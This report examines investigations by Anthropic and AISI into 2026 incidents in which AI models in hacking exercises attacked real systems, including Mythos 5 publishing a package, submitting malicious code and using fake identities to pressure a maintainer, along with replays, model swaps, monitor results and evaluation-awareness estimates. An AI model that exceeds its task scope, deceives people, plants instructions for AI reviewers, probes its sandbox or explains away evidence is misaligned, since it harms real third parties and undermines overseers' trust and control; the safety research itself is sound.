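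A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed two faults in the models as well as the security failure. The September assessment calls these faults recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also concedes that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

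For the new assessment, the researchers read the chains of thought, interrupted saved runs to ask the model questions, examined its activations, and replayed edited transcripts. When a replay lasted more than one turn, another Claude model made up the tool results. Language models also graded most of the output.

Anthropic reports that it trusts the chains of thought and the answers to questions most, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is surprising after what happened in July. Anthropic is most confident in graded results when they compare two versions of a transcript, since a badly calibrated grader should affect both in much the same way.

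### Signs of reality and reminders of scope

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at around its 30th action and committed to publishing the package at around its 67th. The researchers replayed the run from action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, and from action 67. In some replays they edited the tool results to make the surroundings look more real, for example by adding details of genuine security certificates, and in others they made them look more fake. They then let the model continue for five turns.

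At action 67, the signs of reality raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it then acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, whichever version it saw. From action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, and the edits again had no clear effect. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

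Anthropic concludes that knowing it might cause real harm was not enough to deter the model. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the edits to the replays may not have convinced the model that its actions could have real effects. The researchers ended some replays by asking whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 10% of the time in unedited replays and 17% of the time in replays edited to add signs that the situation was real, and the error bars overlap. Since the model usually did not acknowledge any real-world effect even after the edits, most of these replays could not show how it behaves when it expects one.

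The researchers came closer to testing that with a blunter edit, which added a line to a tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This partly supports the July explanation, because the model avoided a target once it was told unmistakably that the target was real. But the result also counts against the idea that any reasonable doubt would have stopped the model.

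The researchers also inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many turns the model took between reading this reminder and reaching the decision.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to momentum, the model's tendency to continue a course of action because it has already been following it. The other two models showed the same pattern. A simpler explanation is that a model gives most weight to the latest message, so any instruction would lose influence over time, whatever the model did in the meantime. Telling these explanations apart would require filling the gap with turns unrelated to the attack, and Anthropic does not report trying this.

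Either way, the prompt mattered, because the reminder, an instruction that the original prompt lacked, stopped the model in most replays, at least for a turn or two. A sentence about scope at the top of the prompt still might not have prevented the incident, since Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions during the run.

### Permission and a way to give up

Opus 4.7 already described the company's site as real in its chain of thought, so it needed no further evidence of that. When the researchers interrupted the run to ask, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also said that it was authorised to access the system. It usually assumed that the organisers of the exercise had an arrangement with the company. The site was reachable from the test network and had the right name. It also contained accounts with names like "ctf", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances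 had left behind. These may have made the site look more like part of the exercise.

The researchers then edited the transcript to change the evidence about either reality or permission.

| Version of the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned the site or tried to get past its login | Any action against the real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
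| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages fit 48 replays of each version, which would make the totals 33, 32, 11 and 0. The difference between 33 and 11 is far too large to be chance, while that between 33 and 32 is negligible. So the model acted largely on its assumption that it had permission. The notice on the site is the more informative of the two successful edits, because a model that obeys a direct prohibition from its operator may only be following orders. The notice was evidence about the target, of a kind the model could have looked for itself. In replays of key moments, its chain of thought included questions about who owned the site or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

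The internal research model's restraint had encouraged Anthropic in July. But when the researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The July report had treated one fortunate outcome as a sign of how the model tends to behave. If the model decides afresh every ten actions, with the same 5.5% chance of stopping each time, about half of such runs would stop within 120 actions, but if its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

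Replacing the company's name with an invented one, or otherwise making its details look fake, reduced the stopping rate to zero, so the name mattered. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning. The model always stopped when they wrote that the situation was real and never when they wrote that it was simulated. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14%, so interrupting the model's reasoning may have had a small effect regardless of the content.

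Changing the rules of the exercise affected the model's behaviour more than realistic details did. The researchers told the model that it could end the task with a command, without losing marks, if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where its target shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Without that option, the model left the real targets alone when it had unmistakable evidence that they were real, but it always went looking for simulated ones.

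The incident with Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion, although nobody has replayed it. The model tried to give up as soon as it had broken its target, and seven more times later, but the command for giving up did not work, and it continued until its budget ran out. An agent with no valid target and no way to stop is likely to find an invalid target eventually, and the scaffold was responsible for both conditions.

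The test set-up also lacked the usual safeguards. Anthropic ran its usual cyber classifiers on the saved transcripts of the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three almost at once, because the instructions describe a cyberattack. Leaving the classifiers on would therefore have made the tests impossible. A different classifier, which checks each action in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. In the few replays after these blocks, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

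### How reliable the models' explanations were

If Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the internet for a simulation, the evidence should also have looked simulated to other copies of it. The researchers showed separate copies each tool result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the run, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. In its chain of thought, it attributed 72% of the results to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

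Anthropic takes the gap as evidence that the context biased the model's reading. Two other differences explain some of the gap. The original model's prompt said there was no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to doubt a realistic-looking web page, and the copies had not read that prompt. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model did not have to mention the matter. Giving each copy the original prompt along with the tool result would show how much of the gap remains.

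The same comparison for the internal research model covers only the period when it was actively testing whether the internet was real. Its chain of thought treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy, which would again have lacked the context of the exercise, put the figure at 66%. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation, so the error was not a one-off.

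During the run, Mythos 5 also changed what it said about its situation. When the researchers interrupted it shortly after it committed to the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 the rate was about 15%. It fell almost to zero after the scaffold replaced the early history with a summary, and stayed there while the model published the package. After a second summary it jumped to about 40%. These changes suggest that the scaffold's summaries influenced what the model said it believed, so an investigator who questioned it at only one point could have got a very different answer depending on when they asked.

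Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). It acknowledged harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13%) than just after a harmless one (17%), but this difference could easily be chance. Anthropic does not describe either effect as large.

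Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it conceded some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. The internal model's statements were also a poor guide to its actions. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

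Confessions need the same caution as denials. The internal model at least partly admitted to biased reasoning every time the researchers asked, but they first told it that it had explained away evidence that the internet was real, then asked whether that was biased. Opus 4.7 similarly conceded in every case that it lacked permission, after being asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's live system. Models often agree with a user who hints at the expected answer. These admissions show that the models could recognise the fault once someone pointed it out, but not that they were aware of it when they acted.

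A model's misleading explanation can also mislead an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to look for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about half when the chain of thought was removed. Investigators who use a language model to find an incident's cause from transcripts should therefore run it both with and without the agent's chain of thought.

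### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for beliefs the models did not express. A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a paragraph of prose. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that typically come before a given word.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens detected words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated. Both results are consistent with unspoken doubt, but the second is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder produces such descriptions when the model has no doubt.

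The autoencoder also described some of the models' answers as rationalisations. It did so consistently in 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and in 10 of the 210 in which the internal model refused in principle but then carried on. There was no reliable signal of this in answers where the internal model acknowledged real targets and stopped. But the models were writing arguments for continuing in the suspect answers, so, as Anthropic points out, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

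Anthropic calls these findings inconclusive on their own, and only weakly suggestive that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The autoencoder's output can include fabrications, and the template lens only scores single words. Anthropic's caution is justified, particularly because Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not help to predict what would change a model's behaviour. Without the white-box analysis, the investigation's main conclusions would be almost the same.

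### Exchanging the model

Investigators can blank a persona file, but an agent can't run without model weights, so the only option is to swap in another model's. Anthropic did this with nine models, including the three that had produced the transcripts. It gave each model the saved history up to just before a harmful action and let it take one turn. The table shows roughly how often some of the models did not proceed.

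| Model taking the next turn | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the transcript | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest of the nine models, generally behave better, with one exception. On the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 held back even less often than the internal model itself. The difference was clearest at the later point, where the internal model had recognised a real company. From there, the internal model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays and Mythos 5.1 in about 14%, but Opus 5 never did. At the earlier point in the same transcript, the much older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused to proceed about 85% of the time, more often than either of the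 newest models.

Opus 5 therefore held back always, hardly ever or about half the time, depending on the transcript. The weights and the situation interacted strongly. An investigator with only Mythos 5's transcript would have concluded that replacing the model with Opus 5 solves the problem, and one with only the internal model's transcript that it achieves nothing.

Another weakness of the swaps is that each new model starts from a history it did not write. By action 67 of Mythos 5's transcript, that history contains dozens of steps in Mythos 5's style, with its reasons for taking them. Another model might continue the pattern, or it might judge those steps more critically than it would its own. It might also never have reached that point by itself. Anthropic adds that a single turn is weak evidence about a whole run, since a model may pause once and then carry on.

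The choice of transcripts also favours the newer models. Anthropic replayed these runs because Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the internal model had caused harm in them. If Opus 5 has a weakness of its own, these three situations probably don't bring it out. A fairer comparison would include runs in which the newer models had behaved badly.

### Running each model from the start

To avoid the inherited history, Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the incidents and ran each model from the beginning. In the main scenario, a capture-the-flag task has no solution within its stated scope, but the model can reach what looks like the internet. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software or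 deceiving a person. They also built coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
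| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These results most strongly implicate Mythos 5's weights. Over 150 runs, the gap between 82% and the next highest rate, 39%, is far too large to be chance. The rebuilt task stated its scope from the start, and Mythos 5 still went outside it in most runs, which suggests that a line stating the scope in the original prompt might not have been enough.

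The evidence for steady improvement is less clear. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although its own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

These rates don't estimate how often the models cause harm in use, because the auditor was trying to provoke it. In its chain of thought for every harmful run, Mythos 5 dismissed either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They were right in these runs, unlike in the incidents.

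### Looking for a cause in training

Attributing the biased reasoning to the model's weights raises the question of how training produced it. Anthropic looked for its origin in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well, but found no single root cause.

The researchers first compared models on 12 simulated scenarios designed to bring out biased reasoning, with a language model scoring each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most earlier models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Anthropic emphasises the improvement. But the scores also make biased reasoning seem an incomplete explanation for what Mythos 5 did, because Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 yet caused severe harm only about a quarter as often in the capture-the-flag scenario. Something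 else, perhaps Mythos 5's greater persistence or skill, must account for much of the difference.

They then searched the training records. In five models, between 1.7% and 4.1% of training episodes contained mild forms of biased reasoning, most often the thought that the tests would not check something. If training had rewarded this habit, it should have become more common as training went on. Instead, it stayed roughly level in three models and fell in the other two, including Mythos 5.

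A rarer pattern looked more like the incident. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the website or application was fake. Most of these episodes came from faulty computer tasks with no proper solution. The websites really were fake, so training may have taught the model to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. That could plausibly have produced the "false belief" in the July explanation, but the pattern became rarer during training. Late in training, it was also more common in Opus 5 than in Mythos 5 on the tasks Anthropic examined, yet Opus 5 did much less harm in the rebuilt scenario.

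The best evidence about the effects of training comes from changing the training. Starting from a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one version with a wider range of alignment environments. These are tasks meant to teach a model where to stop, such as an impossible task in which it earns a reward only by accepting failure. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 in the saved copy to 2.8 in this version, compared with 4.1 in the released Mythos 5.

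Before release, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable, and although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests, the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic now thinks removing the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

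That conclusion is reasonable, although the experiment measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, and Anthropic does not report replaying the PyPI incident with the retrained version. The experiment also used a wider set of environments than the one Anthropic had left out. The released version differed from the other version in another way too, because its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions may be less likely to check whether it has permission. To separate the effects of the two changes, Anthropic would have to make each one alone.

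Another experiment tested whether reward hacking in training could lead to attacks like these. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. Eight production models, including Mythos 5, never attacked.

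This shows that training a model to game its rewards can make it willing to carry out such an attack, but not that reward hacking explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Mythos 5 behaved just as well as every other production model in this simulation, possibly because the task instructions explicitly stated that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason models differ in their attempts to leave the sandbox, but has not confirmed it.

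### Which factor each test implicates

The experiments implicate different parts of the set-up in different incidents.

| Factor | Evidence that implicates it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: no limit on scope | Scope reminder, operator's note | Most directly Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Surroundings: ambiguous signs of permission | Notice on the company's site | Opus 4.7 |
| Scaffold: no working way to give up | Offer of a command to quit | Internal model, and probably Opus 4.6 |
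| The run's own history | Ageing reminders, tool results judged in isolation | Mythos 5 and the internal model, with some evidence for Opus 4.7 |
| Weights | Model swaps, rebuilt scenario | Most clearly Mythos 5 |
| Training: too few alignment environments | Retraining from the midpoint | Mythos 5 |

No experiment was needed to show that the open connection was a cause, since a model cannot attack a company it cannot reach. Closing it would have prevented all four incidents, so in that sense it accounts for 100% of the harm. But another model in Mythos 5's place would often have stopped at the decisive step, so the weights also account for a large share of the same harm. The July report contrasted an operational failure with an alignment failure, and these incidents required both kinds of failure.

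Anthropic designed these experiments, ran them on its own models and chose what to publish. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others check part of the analysis. It has also signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR is to have wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information with it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish what "motives" drove an agent's behaviour.

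The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR had not published its findings. It has published other work on Anthropic since September, including *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but that concerns the speed of the company's research. Until METR publishes its findings, the explanation of why these models acted as they did comes almost entirely from the company that trained them.

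## Whether a reconstruction predicts behaviour in the real setting

To find out why an agent caused harm, investigators usually reconstruct the situation and run the agent again, with simulated tool results to avoid causing real harm. Most of the experiments on the four earlier Claude incidents worked this way. Such experiments explain the original event only if the agent behaves much as it would in the real setting, but a capable model may notice that the situation is simulated.

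Noticing the simulation or the test can change the model's behaviour in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. Simulation awareness is recognising that the surroundings are not real. The model may then attack more freely because nobody will be hurt, which makes the measured rate too high. Evaluation awareness, as the paper uses the term, is recognising that someone is testing the model's alignment, meaning whether it keeps to the limits it has been given. This may lead the model to behave better than usual, making the measured rate too low.

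Capture-the-flag exercises make this harder to determine. They are openly tests of hacking skill on a partly simulated network, so a model that correctly believes it is in an exercise can still be wrong that a particular target is part of the exercise.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

That mistake was central to an incident in July 2026, when AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. People spotted the code and rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

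AISI accepts that its own design helped make this possible. It had deliberately left the internet open so that the models could download tools, and had disabled the usual cyber classifiers. Its instructions did not specifically forbid using the open internet against outsiders or deceiving people. It also had no system for monitoring the runs in real time, and noticed the incident only when its general security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor, an anonymity network.

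In some runs, a mistake in the prompt put the intended route to the solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them. The system prompt also encouraged the models not to give up when an approach failed. But the faulty prompts can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because it also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

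### Correcting the facts in a replay

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI first tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. They had the scaffold summarise the run until just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 clarifications. These included that the internet was live, that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers then either let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another model made up the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

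Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 accurate clarifications about its target. The researchers ran that version 25 times, so the true rate is very probably above 88%. The clarifications did change its answers to questions, and after about four it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

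The gap between words and conduct is harder to interpret because the summary given to the model was contradictory. Even with every clarification in place, it ruled the maintainer out of scope but still listed attacking him or her among the model's next steps, with a note that the attack would not reach the flag. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 remarked on the contradictions. A careful agent should have resolved them in the maintainer's favour, but failing to do so is not quite the same as defying a clear briefing.

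The researchers also compared an answer given at the start with behaviour over the next 50 turns. When they questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the model changed its view during the run, not because it acted against a view it still held. Nothing it saw justified the change. Opus 5, judging only the tool calls and their results, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one.

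Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which is much the same fault as the biased reasoning Anthropic had found. They also counted bad arguments in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file written for an AI coding tool, and it often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers keep such files too. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise.

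Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than any other model, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, so any argument for that view had to be flawed, and the count partly reflects how often each model reached the wrong answer. The change in Mythos 5's answers during the runs is better evidence of bias, because they moved away from the truth while the evidence mostly pointed towards it.

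The replay's baseline also differs from the incident. The model's original summary called the people "personas", and the researchers replaced such wording in every version. Mythos 5 kept attacking anyway, so the misleading wording was not necessary for the attack to continue, but these runs can't show whether it helped to start the attack.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends somewhat on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not for Mythos 5.1 or the two OpenAI models. "Continuing" also included preparing for an attack, and models that stopped usually left their earlier harmful actions in place.

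### A hundred new scenarios

The replay starts after the attack has begun, so it can't show how often a model would start one. To measure that, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each begins with a summary of failed attempts and names the permitted targets. Opus 5 acts as the auditor. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

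| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
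| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Equal rates can have different causes. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, so it might attack if that were easier. Opus 5.5's stated reasons were the limits of the task. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model reached its text limit in 153 of 200 runs.

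The results also depend heavily on whether an attack is already under way when the model takes over. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack they inherited in the replay, but hardly ever got as far as delivering malicious code in the new scenarios. The replay's looser definition of attacking explains some of this difference. The rest suggests that these models are much better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one. An investigator who ran only the new scenarios would think them almost safe, even though the replay alone would make them look nearly as dangerous as Mythos 5 in some respects.

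AISI based the scenarios on past incidents, so they may expose some models' weaknesses better than others', as may the transcripts that Anthropic replayed. Anthropic similarly warns that different rates in its own audits may partly reflect a failure to find the version of a set-up most likely to make a particular model fail.

### Better training or recognition of a test

*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which Anthropic published on the same day, 23 October, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. The most serious was the attack on the open-source project. In six of the other eight, according to XenoSpectrum, it repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer. Anthropic considered the attack on the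 project about as serious as the PyPI incident, but a somewhat smaller departure from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better. These findings are not fully independent, because the teams shared and discussed their results as they worked. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that their alignment was being tested.

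The best evidence for training comes from Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which a copy of Mythos 5 trained on more alignment tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released model. The newer models' explanations are also consistent with this, since they mostly cited scope or harm as their reason for refusing. But a model that suspects it is being tested could give the same reasons.

AISI found that models' suspicion of being evaluated rose as attacks fell. Mythos 5 mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The researchers' reading of the replay transcripts suggested that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, and that it may partly explain why Opus 5.5 made no attacks.

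Suppose Opus 5 is as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. For suspicion alone to explain the whole drop in the attack rate from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in roughly 98% of runs. For Mythos 5.1, the figure would be over 99%.

Estimates from models' activations are far lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If awareness had prevented 35% of attacks, a rate of 60% would have fallen only to 39%. On those numbers, most of the improvement came from something else, probably training.

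That conclusion is tentative, because the audits covered other situations and a hacking challenge may arouse more suspicion. cheema also objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, so a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result. Training and awareness may not be separate causes either, because tasks that teach a model where to stop could also teach it to recognise a test of whether it stops.

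One way to separate these explanations would be to tell Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment evaluation. If it still attacked in most runs, recognising the evaluation could not by itself explain why its successors hold back. If it stopped, the case that better training explains their restraint would be much weaker.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the scenario that Anthropic rebuilt for its September assessment, Mythos 5.1 did severe harm about 40% as often as Mythos 5. In AISI's scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code about 0.5% as often. The measures differ, but the reconstructed exercises were similar, and Mythos 5 did worse in both by very different margins.

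### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation it often recognised

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the same kind of simulated challenge in September 2026, and simulation awareness was a bigger problem this time. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The researchers had again switched off the cyber safeguards.

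Astra often identified its environment as artificial. In the later set of 300 runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated 89% of the time, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the other models. It sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident.

Souly and colleagues had already tried to make the simulation more convincing. They gave the auditor tools for calculating details it had been getting wrong, such as file fingerprints, and let it correct a mistake that Astra had spotted. Astra found real errors, but it also reported some that didn't exist. In one run, it called a fingerprint synthetic for supposedly having 63 characters instead of 64, but the fingerprint had 64.

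Simulation awareness does not fully explain the attacks. The researchers took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The line did not make the surroundings look more real, so believing they were fake can't have been enough to produce most of the attacks, and ambiguity about the rules also mattered. Astra also attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

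The scaffold also contributed, through its automatic replies. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No person was there to answer, so the scaffold sent its standard message telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. An automatic reply saying that nobody could grant permission might have produced a different rate.

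Astra and Sol rank in the opposite order in another reconstruction. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. The flagged cases included using a service's credentials to read Slack messages and bypassing a safeguard on live software. Both results can be right, because a model may behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse when a hacking challenge seems impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

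### Checking a reconstruction

The simplest check is to count how often the model says it is in a test, but the result depends heavily on the method. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 2% of its chains of thought, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was a test of alignment. The question may have prompted the thought, or the model may have had it without writing it down. With Astra, automated tools sometimes missed such statements in full transcripts, so the researchers had to examine each message separately. If the auditor can go back and fix its mistakes, a count that leaves out the abandoned versions will miss some of the occasions when the model noticed the test.

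A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated also has to be compared with how often it makes that claim when they are real. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. They conclude that such a claim is not strong evidence of a simulation, and recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model makes it. This seems right for hacking exercises, since Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people. In ordinary work, a rate as low as 0.76% would make the claim a fairly good sign that the surroundings were simulated. Even in a hacking exercise, if a model correctly recognises a simulation and then attacks, the attack shows that it will break the rules of a task, but is weaker evidence that it would harm someone real.

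Investigators can also vary how realistic the reconstruction is and see whether behaviour changes. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with their clarifications, and Mythos 5's attack rate did not change. As in Anthropic's replays, though, the model may not have accepted the new information. Real tool results rarely include a statement that they are real, so a sentence saying that the internet is live may itself look staged.

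Starting from a real transcript gives the model a history that no auditor had to invent. In the replay of AISI's incident, only 9% of Mythos 5's runs included speculation about whether its tool results were simulated, so the copy was fairly convincing for that model. This approach has the usual limits of replays and model swaps. It also covers only what happens after the chosen starting point, and everything after the first new turn is again invented.

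Real logs provide the most direct comparison. In AISI's original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), a ratio of about seven to one. In the reconstruction's hundred scenarios, the models tried to deliver malicious code in 60% and 7% of runs, a ratio of nearly nine to one. The reconstruction ranked the two models correctly, but its rates were more than twice the real ones, even though it counted only the most serious stage of an attack. The ratios may be similar by chance, since one more unsanctioned run by Sol would have halved the ratio in the original tests. AISI wrote the scenarios after the incident, so they did not predict it.

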